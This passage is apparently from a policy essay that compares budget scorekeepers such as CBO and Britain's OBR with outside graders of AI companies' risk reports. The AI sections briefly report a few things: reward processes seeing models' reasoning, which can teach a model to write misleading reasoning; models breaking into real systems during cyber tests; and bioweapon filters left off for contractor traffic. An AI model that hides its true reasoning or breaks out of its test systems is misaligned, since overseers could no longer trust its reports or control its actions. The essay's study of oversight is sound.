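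Sponsors may also prefer no dynamic score. Wendy Edelberg, who once led CBO's macroeconomic analysis, points out in the podcast that a sponsor who expects enormous growth won't welcome an official estimate of modest growth. The sponsor can do better by quoting the conventional score and saying it leaves out the real benefits. Elmendorf thinks this makes the estimate more worthwhile, since Congress learns something when an effect turns out to be small.

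### How accurate has CBO been?

CBO regularly compares its projections with actual results. For fiscal 2025, it used its June 2024 projections, updated to account for later laws (CBO 2026).

| Fiscal 2025 | Actual, $ billion | Error in the June 2024 projection | Average size of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5,235 | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | 7,016 | 2% too low | 3% |
| Deficit | 1,781 | Too high by 0.7% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

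CBO underestimated revenue by $334 billion. Customs duties account for $118 billion of that, because President Trump raised tariffs after CBO made the projection. The errors in revenue and spending partly cancelled out, so CBO's deficit projection was off by less than its revenue projection.

The averages in the last column ignore the direction of errors. Projections that were 6% too high one year and 6% too low the next would have an average error of 6% and no bias. OpenTheBooks' *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a critical report from an advocacy group, finds that between 1983 and 2024 CBO overestimated revenue about as often as it underestimated it. The report calls CBO's routine forecasts generally reliable but its scores of landmark laws "far off the mark".

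That second charge is much harder to test. A baseline projection can be checked against the government's accounts, but a score estimates the difference between two budgets, only one of which ever exists.

### Checking a single law

In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) extra money to pursue unpaid tax. CBO expected the funding to raise $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde later told CBO that the true figure was $1.3 billion, or 18% of the estimate, and asked how CBO would avoid such errors.

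In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), CBO replied that the $1.3 billion came from specific initiatives, such as pursuing rich people who had filed no return, and that the IRS had not tracked everything it collected with the new money. The IRS had also been slow to hire auditors and had spent the money differently from the plan it gave CBO, and Congress had taken some of the money back. CBO had already lowered its projections in February 2024. So the 18% doesn't measure CBO's error, but CBO can't show that its forecast was right. Even with perfect records, somebody would have to estimate what taxpayers would have paid without the extra auditors.

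*New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates*, from the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union (NTUF), describes another case. In 2022 CBO estimated that new tax credits for electric vehicles would cost about $14 billion over a decade. Later estimates ranged from about $200 billion (CBO) to $400 billion (the Penn Wharton Budget Model), partly because of how the Treasury treated leased cars. The first estimate was almost certainly far too low, but Congress repealed the credits in 2025, so nobody will know what they would have cost over the full ten years.

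The other case is the expansion of Medicaid in the 2010 health reform. CBO projected 16 million new enrolees by 2019, assuming that every state took part. Enrolment reached 15 million, but only about three-fifths of the states had joined. If those states were typical in size, full participation would have meant about 25 million. The forecast was close because CBO's overestimate of how many states would join nearly cancelled out its underestimate of how many people would enrol in each.

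NTUF supports a bill by Representative Andy Barr that would require CBO to publish follow-up reviews of major laws. If a law's actual effect differed from the estimate by more than 10%, CBO would have to explain why. CBO's revenue projections for the whole government miss by 6% on average, and single provisions are harder to predict, so the estimates for most major laws would probably miss by more than 10%. That may be fine, because the explanations are the useful part of the reviews. The bill would also require federal agencies to give CBO the data it needs, which could have helped with the IRS. Even with that data, CBO couldn't directly observe what would have happened without the law.

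A published range would make some misses less surprising. NTUF says it persuaded CBO to summarise the main uncertainties beside its headline figures. In January 2026 CBO told Congress that it expected to produce a range for a bill on Medicare drug payments. The bill concerns negotiated prices that don't begin until 2028. Readers can also check ranges as a group. If CBO expects eight in ten results to fall inside its ranges and only four in ten do, the ranges are too narrow. Congress would still need a single figure to decide whether a bill stays within its limit.

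### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risks. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic then concludes, in one short paragraph that quantifies neither the benefits nor the risks, that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do good.

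Anthropic describes in more detail the good it thinks it can do. It can favour beneficial uses of AI, such as tools for reading biological data. It can work out how to make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, which it thinks a company can do properly only at the frontier. And it can warn governments about the dangers more credibly than an outsider could.

Most of these benefits resemble the growth expected from a tax cut. They are plausible and could be large, but they depend on how other people respond. A leading company also speeds up its rivals, and that harm should be counted alongside the benefits. The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that others copy its models' outputs, use Claude to build their own systems, and invest more when they see what is possible. In February Anthropic had called such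 effects a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". Leiserson's complaint about tax cuts applies here, because Anthropic passes its own test by counting the benefits of staying ahead but still treats the harm of speeding everyone up as a caveat.

Anthropic reasonably argues that the benefits don't have to be very large if the risks are low. It says the benefits section may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. For now, then, the conclusion depends mainly on the risk ratings.

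### The right answer from weak evidence

METR examined one of those ratings. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate research were no longer useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why that survey could not support a rating of "very low".

The central question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%.

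Five of the 16 participants initially chose something higher. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that following up only on the worrying answers could push the result downwards. METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could speed up research dangerously well before full automation, while people still chose the direction of the research.

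METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's rating was a little like CBO's Medicaid forecast, a good answer with flawed reasoning behind it. METR assessed the quality of the reasoning separately from whether it agreed with each claim. Graders should do the same, because a company that is right for poor reasons may be wrong about its next model.

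METR's review did not cover the benefits. On those, thezvi thinks that several of Anthropic's claims have merit but fall "far short" of what people had hoped for from the company, and that Anthropic can't be objective about whether it should continue. Anthropic reached the same favourable conclusion in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by then the company also had an unreleased system, Model 2, which employees use heavily and which it has no plans to sell. Outsiders can't use such a model directly, so the case for building it depends even more on indirect benefits.

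### Risk has no common unit

CBO can compare a farm bill with a highway bill because both scores are in dollars. Lucas (2024), in *Discussion of: Dynamic Scoring*, calls budget scores "the price system facing federal policymakers" and considers them most valuable for small trade-offs, such as how much disaster relief the government could fund by raising flood insurance deductibles. People grading AI commitments have no common unit for comparing a slightly higher chance of a pandemic with a discount for charities.

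CBO has a common unit, but it still attempts less than Anthropic does. When it analyses a cure for a disease, it counts the government's share of the treatment cost, later savings on health care, and the taxes and spending that come with longer lives, but not the value of the longer lives themselves. A drug that keeps pensioners alive can even score worse because the government pays their pensions for longer. Congress decides whether the drug is worth the money. Anthropic's cost-benefit test requires both the estimates and that kind of judgement.

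Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. In its August report, Anthropic gave probabilities for a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19, and thezvi lists those probabilities.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given group tries to make the weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
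| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for any of ten groups | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 50 |

The last row matches the overall range that thezvi quotes from the report, and its high end is 400 times its low end. If such an attack did $20 trillion of damage, the expected loss per decade would be between $1 billion and $400 billion. A $50 billion benefit would easily pass the test at the low end and badly fail it at the high end, and a grader would still have to guess how much any one model changes the odds. The high estimates are too low in thezvi's view, especially for accidental release.

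A grader should therefore not issue a cost-benefit verdict. The grader can report claimed benefits in a separate statement beside the grade, as CBO did with the less certain effects of immigration, and should report costs of the same kind next to them.

| Claim | What a grader can check | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors copy our safety measures | How many adopt a named measure by a named date | Whether they would have done so anyway |
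| We help governments act | Which laws the company supported or opposed | Whether its support changed the result |
| Scientists benefit from our tools | How many use them: more than 10,000 in four weeks, by Anthropic's count in February | What they discovered that they would otherwise have missed |
| We speed up our rivals | Known cases of rivals copying a model's outputs | How much sooner dangerous models arrive |

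### Ten quiet years

CBO gets results to check its forecasts against every year, while a grader of catastrophic risk may never get any. Suppose one grader puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%, twenty times as high. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first grader would have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second an 82% chance. Someone who initially thought the two graders equally likely to be right should now be only 55% confident in the first. Reaching 95% would take about 150 years without a catastrophe, and the models would be very different by then.

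A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence when the danger would have become visible quickly. METR could draw a conclusion from a few months without reports of automated research because many people were using Opus 4.6, and some of them would probably have noticed and reported it. This reasoning does not work for an attack that would be rare even if the safeguards were useless.

Anthropic's February report lists real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million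 exchanges. The February rating therefore relied partly on a safeguard that was missing from all of those exchanges, and the absence of a disaster would not have revealed the gap.

### What a grader can check instead

Graders can get timely results from a company's record of delivering on dated promises and from its predictions about its own tests. In the August report, thezvi found scores for how well three models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Someone extrapolating from the first two scores would have expected the third to be lower. Before each new model, a grader could ask the company for a range that it is 80% confident will contain the score. Over 20 predictions, about 16 ranges should contain the score. The grader would also have to publish the width of the ranges, because a company could always be right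 by predicting a score between 0% and 100%.

Companies can influence these results because they train the models and often run the tests. Old tests also become less useful as models improve. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's judgement of the biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that the company had introduced its newest automated test for the more serious biological threshold in May, with an earlier model. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

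A grader can compare incidents with earlier claims. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The change was sensible, but an outsider can't tell how large it was, because neither rating has a number attached. A company could fix this by giving each rating a range of probabilities and saying beforehand what kind of incident would change its rating.

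Anthropic already has a version of the follow-up review that Barr wants from CBO. Its policy requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy cases where safeguards departed from the previous report's description, and what they meant for the level of risk. The August report disclosed several embarrassing cases. In one, training had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the process that rewards them, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all such leaks were removed, and then found more. It put the rate at 2.7% of training episodes for Mythos 5, and its new controls aim for less than 0.1%, according to a news item carried by Webull. The next report can show whether the company met that target.

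It is better to record who found each problem, how long it had lasted, and which earlier claim it contradicted than to simply count incidents, which would penalise the company for this candour. The eleven months without filters should count against the February description of the safeguards, but the company's decision to publish the lapse should count in its favour.

Outside testing can catch some of these faults earlier. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. But attacking a filter shows only how well it works on the traffic it screens. Testers who found Anthropic's filters excellent would still have missed the 133 million exchanges that never passed through them. A grader should therefore ask outsiders to test both how often the safeguard stops an attack and what share of the traffic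 it covers.

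## What makes a scorekeeper independent, and to whom does it answer?

Outside testers can find a missing safeguard only if a company lets them look for it, and the public hears about it only if the testers are free to publish. Budget scorekeepers need the same access and freedom to publish, and both depend on the politicians whose plans they score. Congress pays for CBO, and either chamber can dismiss its director. The British chancellor appoints the head of the OBR. Since both offices answer to somebody, it is more useful to ask which decisions politicians can still make for them than whether they are fully independent.

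### Five tests of independence

A scorekeeper's independence depends on who appoints and removes its head, who funds it, whether its staff can get the data they need, who controls publication, and who chooses the methods. A politician who wants a better score may need to control only one of these. For example, a chancellor who can't change a forecast may be able to go without one.

| Test | CBO | OBR |
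|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Leaders of both chambers appoint the director for four years; either chamber can remove the director | The chancellor appoints the chair for five years; a committee of MPs must consent to the appointment and to any dismissal |
| Funding | Congress votes on it every year | The Treasury provides it |
| Data | The director can ask federal agencies directly | The law gives a right to government information |
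| Publication | CBO publishes every formal estimate but keeps preliminary ones confidential | The OBR publishes its own forecasts, but the chancellor chooses the date of the Budget |
| Methods | CBO builds its own models, but Congress sets many baseline rules | The OBR chooses its methods, but the Treasury issues guidance on its duties |

Both chambers of Congress must agree to appoint a CBO director, but either can remove one. The statute, which Budget Counsel reproduces, provides that the director "may be removed by either House by resolution" and requires no reason. Agreement can be slow, and although Congress passed the Budget Act in July 1974, CBO began only in February 1975, when Alice Rivlin became its first director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*. In Britain, the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* lets the chancellor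 choose the OBR's chair with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

Both offices are vulnerable to budget cuts. Swagel asked Congress for $76.3 million for fiscal 2027 in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*. Pay and benefits would take 85% of that, so a large cut would reduce CBO's staff. The OBR has only about 52 employees, and the department whose plans it examines provides its budget of about £6.4 million a year.

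A scorekeeper can have a legal right to data and still not get it. The statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 2—The Congress* lets CBO's director seek information directly from federal agencies, but CBO often has to negotiate an agreement that specifies which analysts may see sensitive records and for how long. It also can't obtain figures that an agency never collected, such as the full return on the extra money for tax enforcement.

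Congress controls a good deal of CBO's method. By law, CBO's baseline must assume that certain expiring programmes and taxes continue, and that Social Security pays full benefits even after its trust fund runs out. In January 2026 CBO told Congress that these assumptions had added $3.1 trillion, before interest, to the deficits it projected for 2026 to 2035. Continuing programmes added $1.8 trillion and paying full benefits added $1.7 trillion, while continuing taxes subtracted $0.4 trillion. In the UK, the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the OBR to follow guidance in a charter that the Treasury writes, but doesn't let the Treasury dictate forecasting methods.

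Some political control of scorekeepers is legitimate. Congress uses budget scores to enforce its own rules, so it has a fair claim to define what they measure. That claim is much weaker when Congress changes the definition for one bill, as it did in 2025 by letting a Senate chairman choose the baseline.

### CBO under attack

Republican leaders attacked CBO in 2025 while it was scoring the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Speaker Mike Johnson called some of its estimates "wildly inaccurate" and complained that it assumed economic growth of only 1.8%. *Pressure Growing on Hill for CBO Reforms* (2025), published by The Washington Stand, an advocacy group's news site, collects several proposals for changing the agency. Tom Jones, who chairs the conservative American Accountability Foundation, wanted congressional leaders to install a new director and said CBO recruited from left-wing universities.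 William Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wanted outside economists to audit CBO's models.

An audit could improve CBO's work without threatening its independence, but replacing a director after an unwelcome score would teach the next director to avoid such scores. The complaint about growth was also partly misdirected. Richard Stern of the conservative Heritage Foundation told the same outlet that Congress's rules had kept growth effects out of the 2017 tax cut's score. Soon afterwards, CBO included them in an outlook that Stern called "pretty spot-on".

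Beach was also founding the Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill to compete directly with CBO. Competition can expose mistakes, and Yale's Budget Lab already publishes its own estimates. But if Congress could choose among official scorekeepers after seeing their numbers, it would have another way to pick the score it wanted. Rivals are most useful when they publish alongside an official scorekeeper that Congress has chosen beforehand.

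The pressure continued after the bill became law. At a hearing in November 2025, members questioned Swagel about an independent audit, according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025). On 15 January 2026, Representative Cory Mills introduced a one-sentence resolution to remove Swagel, which gives no reason (U.S. House of Representatives, *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office*, 2026). A bill to rename the agency the "China Budget Office" appeared in the House the same day, according to govinfo's *Congressional Budget Office*. The resolution was still in committee in June, according to BillTrack50's *HRes1006* (2026).

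Congress appears to have raised CBO's budget despite the speeches criticizing the agency. CBO had $70 million in fiscal 2025 and asked for $75.8 million for 2026, according to OpenTheBooks. Swagel's later request implies that Congress provided about $74.8 million, an increase of nearly 7%. Appropriators evidently still wanted the agency's services, but the increase doesn't show that the director's job was safe.

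The current CBO director's term ends on 3 January 2027, because by law every director's term ends on that date the year before a presidential election. Democrats will then control both chambers and can choose a successor, but the law lets the director stay until they do. Replacing a director at the end of a term is normal, but CBO would lose credibility if Democrats chose a successor mainly for party loyalty.

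A longer term protects an appointee from pressure, but it also makes the choice of appointee matter more. On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead the Government Accountability Office for 15 years. The Government Accountability Office can sue the administration for illegally withholding money that Congress has approved. Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, reports that the office has repeatedly found such violations under its acting head but has not sued. Democrats called the nomination an attempt to avoid oversight. Ueland has long experience as a Senate budget aide, so the objection is about loyalty rather than competence. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the term will outlast Trump's presidency by more than a decade.

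### Britain's missing forecast

On 23 September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year in tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day in office, 17 days earlier, and had offered to update it, but he didn't accept. The OBR had the staff, data and methods to produce a forecast, but Kwarteng controlled whether the public saw one with the plan.

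The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the government's borrowing costs rose so fast that the Bank of England had to buy bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts. The turmoil arose partly because investors disliked the amount of borrowing, interest rates were rising around the world, and pension funds had made risky use of borrowed money. The missing OBR forecast gave investors another reason to doubt that the government had a plan for paying its debts.

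Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, passed under the next government. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing tax or spending measures worth more than 1% of national output, a threshold the government set. In 2022 that was about £25 billion, so the rule would have covered Kwarteng's plan. If a chancellor ignores the rule, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish an assessment as soon as it can. Temporary emergency measures are exempt.

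Under the Act, the chancellor can no longer choose whether a large plan gets scored. The chancellor can still go ahead after a bad score, and a later Parliament could repeal the Act. The Act also leaves out many smaller measures, which a government could announce separately as long as their combined cost stayed below the limit.

### The forecast that came out early

On 26 November 2025 the OBR accidentally made its forecast, which contained the main Budget measures, available online before Chancellor Rachel Reeves had announced them. Journalists found it by guessing the web address. The OBR's investigation traced the error to weaknesses in how it published documents and found that somebody had also opened its March forecast early. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

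Hughes had also been in a public dispute with the government. On 28 November he gave the Treasury Committee a timeline of the forecasts the OBR had sent to ministers. It showed that by the end of October the OBR expected Reeves to meet her main budget target with £4.2 billion to spare, before counting new measures. In early November Reeves had given a speech that stressed the weakness of the public finances. Her opponents accused her of misleading the country, and the government replied that she needed a larger safety margin.

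The early release was serious enough to explain the resignation, and the dispute doesn't prove that ministers forced Hughes out. But outsiders can't easily tell which of the two led to the resignation. The chancellor chooses the next chair, and the Treasury Committee's veto over that choice matters most when a chair has left in such circumstances. The Treasury advertised the job in February and March 2026 with a five-year term, according to HM Treasury's *Chair Budget Responsibility Committee* (2026).

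An AI grader could suffer a similar failure. Graders who see an unreleased model's test results need to keep those results secure, and an accidental leak would give companies a good reason to withdraw access. The OBR's small budget is relevant because a body with the legal right to confidential information also needs the money to protect it.

### How Hungary emptied its fiscal council

In 2008 Hungary created an independent Fiscal Council, chaired by George Kopits, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund. Its staff made their own forecasts and estimated the cost of proposed laws. After the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, the council criticised the new government's budget plans. Before the end of that year, parliament cut almost all of the council's funding, and the analysts had to leave.

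Hungary's parliament kept the council's name but gave it three new seats, for a chair, the central bank governor and the head of the state audit office. The new council had no comparable staff to produce its own analysis. Yet the constitution that took effect in 2012 gave it the power to block a budget, which the old council never had, and this made it, on paper, one of the strongest fiscal councils in Europe.

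The case shows why formal power is a poor measure of independence. A council that relies on the government's numbers will struggle to justify a veto, even if the constitution grants it one. Kopits's council could only publish advice, but it could explain where that advice came from. An AI review committee with the power to stop a release would have the same weakness if it saw only the developer's risk assessment.

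Hungary's government had an unusually large majority, so the same manoeuvre would be harder in the United States. Congress could still weaken CBO by cutting its funding in an ordinary spending bill. Laws that protect a director from dismissal do little for the analysts if legislators can stop paying them.

### Neutral staff and slanted rules

Independent scorekeepers can also have too much influence. In *Broken Budgeting*, Sarin, a Yale law professor and former Treasury official, writes that members of Congress often refuse to vote on a bill until they see its score. Sarin accepts that scorekeepers are neutral but argues that their rules work against progressive policies. The rules count the first ten years of spending on children or the climate but leave out most of the benefits, which arrive later or are hard to express in dollars.

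In Sarin's view, the scoring process can be "neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs". For example, CBO estimated in 2021 that a plan for universal preschool would cost $109 billion over a decade. Analysts had to guess which states would join and how many parents would enrol their children. But even a perfect ten-year estimate would miss most of what the children might later earn, because they would still be at school when the decade ended.

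Conservatives make a similar complaint when they object that conventional scores leave out the growth from tax cuts. Both sides want scorekeepers to count more of the benefits they expect from their own policies. The existing rules could still be unfair to both, but the disagreement suggests that changing them requires a political decision. CBO similarly says it makes no policy recommendations because they inevitably involve value judgements.

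Sarin wants analysts to publish a fuller range of costs and benefits, including effects on child poverty. Voters would learn more, and the official score would not have to change. Replacing the score with one broad verdict would be riskier. Somebody would have to decide how many dollars a reduction in poverty was worth, and politicians would have a strong reason to influence that person.

Graders of AI companies already make such choices. The Future of Life Institute gives "existential safety" one-sixth of a company's overall grade. A company that considers human extinction a remote danger could find this unfair even if every reviewer applied the criteria honestly. The institute answers that companies trying to build superhuman systems should have a plan for controlling them. Readers can judge that disagreement for themselves if they can see the separate grades and change the weights, but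 not if they see only the average.

### Can outsiders check the model?

Scorekeepers ask politicians to trust numbers from computer models that few people can run. For years, critics have wanted CBO to publish its code, and members of Congress have regularly introduced a "CBO Show Your Work Act" since 2017. The agency has recently released more of its code. *A Good Start*, a post in a critical series on the scorekeepers, counts 24 public collections of CBO code, up from six in summer 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) puts the number at 25. In February 2026, it released code for ten models, including those for tariffs and the Social Security trust funds.

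The critics welcomed this but noted that outsiders can't follow an estimate from those separate models to a final score. CBO says it doesn't release everything mainly because some models rely on confidential data and because preparing code for public use takes time away from Congress's requests, which already exceed what its staff can handle. Removing the confidential data may not be enough to protect it, because someone with the model and CBO's published results could sometimes work out the inputs.

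The Joint Committee on Taxation is more secretive. It gives an estimate only to the member who asked for it, and its staff won't confirm that they received a request, according to its *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities*. The staff argue that confidentiality helps them serve both parties. That is a good reason to protect a member's unfinished proposal, but it doesn't explain why the committee, according to *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring*, cites research on how taxpayers respond to tax rates without disclosing the figures it uses in its own models.

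The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) runs the same tax changes through a model from the Budget Lab at Yale and one from the Policy Simulation Library. The estimates are unofficial, and the table shows how closely they agree.

| Tax change, effect on revenue over ten years | Budget Lab, $ billion | Policy Simulation Library, $ billion |
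|---|---|---|
| Raise the top income tax rate from 37% to 39.6% | +459 | +465 |
| Cut the top rate on long-term capital gains from 20% to 18% | −220 | −122 |
| Raise a deduction for business owners from 20% to 25% | −199 | −67 |

The models' estimates are nearly the same for the top income tax rate but differ by a factor of three for the business deduction. Both models are open, so the researchers could look for the reasons. On capital gains, the Budget Lab assumes a lower rate encourages people to sell more assets, while the other model by default assumes no response. But using the same assumption in both would widen the gap, so the cause probably lies in the underlying data. Both models start from a public sample of 2015 tax returns and have to estimate much of what has changed since.

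Open code therefore helps people find the source of a disagreement but doesn't settle it. The Joint Committee has newer, confidential tax records, so its closed model may well be more accurate than either open model. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the code and assumptions and let a second team with legal access to the records check the results.

AI graders also have to choose how much of their work to publish. SaferAI published its marks and the reasons for them, so a reader can redo the grading. But publishing the questions from a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could spread dangerous information and let developers train their models to pass. For such a test, a grader can instead publish the scoring method and have another qualified team repeat the test in private.

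Publishing the grading method might also help companies write frameworks that score well without reducing risk. Budget scorekeepers already accept the possibility of such gaming when they give legislators confidential estimates of unfinished bills. Publication at least gives rivals and critics the same information as those being graded.

### Who checks the AI graders?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute pass some of the five tests easily. Both choose their own researchers and methods, and the companies they grade can't dismiss them, force them to raise a score, or stop them from publishing. They do much worse on access to data. SaferAI's study relied on public frameworks, and the institute could add only what companies chose to send, so a developer can withhold evidence from both.

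SaferAI also had a conflict of interest. It helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework and then ranked that framework third out of twelve, as Stelling and colleagues disclosed in their study. G42 scored 24%, just ahead of Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. If the researchers had been too generous by five points, a small error for marks that depend so much on judgement, G42 would belong in fifth place.

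An innocent explanation for the good result is that people who know what a strong framework should contain ought to be able to help write one. Disclosing SaferAI's help lets readers know that the score may be biased, but they still can't tell by how much. CBO also advises on bills before it scores them, but it helps committees run by either party and must score nearly every bill they approve. SaferAI could come closer to that standard by offering the same advice to every company. Better still, researchers from another organisation could grade any framework that SaferAI helped write.

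The Future of Life Institute has a different conflict, because it campaigns on the subject it grades. It organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Low grades for companies support its case. By contrast, CBO makes no recommendations, limits its employees' political activities and considers whether its outside advisers are politically active.

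Campaigning doesn't make the institute's findings wrong. Its reviewers do the grading, its report gives the evidence, and groups unconcerned about AI risk have shown little interest in doing the work. But the institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, and it could publish them without names. It could also add reviewers who oppose its campaigns and show whether their grades differ. If the grades were similar, companies would find it harder to dismiss the results as advocacy.

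A scorekeeper's funding can also affect its independence. METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. That arrangement is better than a fee that depends on the result, but a tester that needs early access to a developer's next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it isn't paid.

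Private graders also answer to fewer people than CBO does. The National Taxpayers Union compares the House Budget Committee to the agency's board of directors, and members of Congress can question CBO's director in public. CBO published answers to 37 of their written questions in 2025. An AI company that thinks its grade is wrong can complain, but nobody can require the grader to reply. Graders could fix this themselves by publishing companies' objections alongside their own replies, without letting a company delay or veto the grade.

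### What Anthropic lets outsiders review

Reviewers whom a company invites may see confidential evidence, but the company usually decides much of what they examine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that oversees parts of the company's policy, approves its outside reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to hire a friendly reviewer, but it is a weaker safeguard than having a public body choose, because the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

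Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow cases. The Trust can also ask for one, which gives people other than the executives a way to start it. The yearly compliance review happens without a request, but it covers only procedure.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey shows why that matters. A reviewer who checked only procedure would probably have recorded that Anthropic ran the survey and reported the results, without examining whether the survey could support the company's risk rating.

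Confidentiality limits what these reviewers can tell the public. Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep secret a model's design and any details that would help an attacker. But a reviewer should be free to publish an overall conclusion, to state whether missing information prevented a firmer one, and to say when the company's redactions hide something important, without revealing what it is.

METR and the biological-risk reviewers at MCNAIR can do some outside review, but two specialised reviews are not an industry. Companies could help create one by promising reviewers regular work several years ahead. They should make those contracts hard to cancel, since a reviewer who can lose next year's work after a critical report is in much the same position as a CBO director facing a vote for removal.

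### Public alternatives

Two American proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would use licensed organisations to verify developers' safety work. Neither is law as of December 2026. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any federal bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Licensing verifiers would let the government set minimum standards for expertise and conflicts of interest. It wouldn't by itself make them independent, because the company might still choose and pay its verifier. Suppose five licensed verifiers are honest but each have a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. If the government assigns one at random, the chance of a wrong approval is 30%. If the company can privately consult all five and publish only the most favourable result, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83%, or 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>.

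Licensing rules should therefore prevent companies from hiding unfavourable reviews, and preferably from choosing their own reviewers. They should also restrict what other work a reviewer can do for the same client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after a huge accounting fraud. An auditor in that position can keep the audit and still lose more than half its income from the client if it loses the other work.

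AI companies can't choose or dismiss the EU's AI Office, a public body that can demand documents and evaluate powerful models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This gives it much better access than a private grader has. But the office is not independent of the European Commission. It is part of the Commission, a political executive that also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. Confidentiality rules also limit what its staff can publish.

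The US government also tests models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving it access to leading models up to 30 days early. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government has good reasons to hide instructions for an attack that a model discovered, but they don't justify hiding which kinds of tests it runs or what standard it applies. Without that information, nobody outside can tell whether an approved model did well or faced an easy test.

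| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Main question about independence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Who would choose and pay the licensed verifiers? |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not law | The same |
| Illinois's yearly independent audits | Enacted but not yet required | Can auditors criticise a client without losing it? |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the law since 2 August 2026 | Can officials resist political pressure from the Commission? |
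| US testing before release | In use, but voluntary | How can the public check tests whose details are secret? |

Governments could combine the advantages of these arrangements. A public body could assign qualified private reviewers, pay them from a fee on all large developers, and guarantee them access to the evidence. The reviewers would remove dangerous details and publish their conclusions on a fixed date, without approval from the company or a minister. A legislature could question them about their methods afterwards but could not change a grade.

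## Do independent scorekeepers reduce gaming?

Even an independent, well-informed scorekeeper may change nothing, because politicians can ignore it or find new ways around it. The best evidence on whether scrutiny works comes from the European Union. Governments there have faced numerical budget limits since the 1990s, and many later set up fiscal councils, which are independent bodies that check budgets and forecasts. Limits alone seem to have led governments to use accounting tricks, especially where the public could see little of the budget. Governments with independent scrutiny have forecast more accurately, but it is hard to show that the scrutiny was the cause. The clearest documented effect of AI grades is that companies disclosed more while one index was grading them.

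### Debt that the deficit left out

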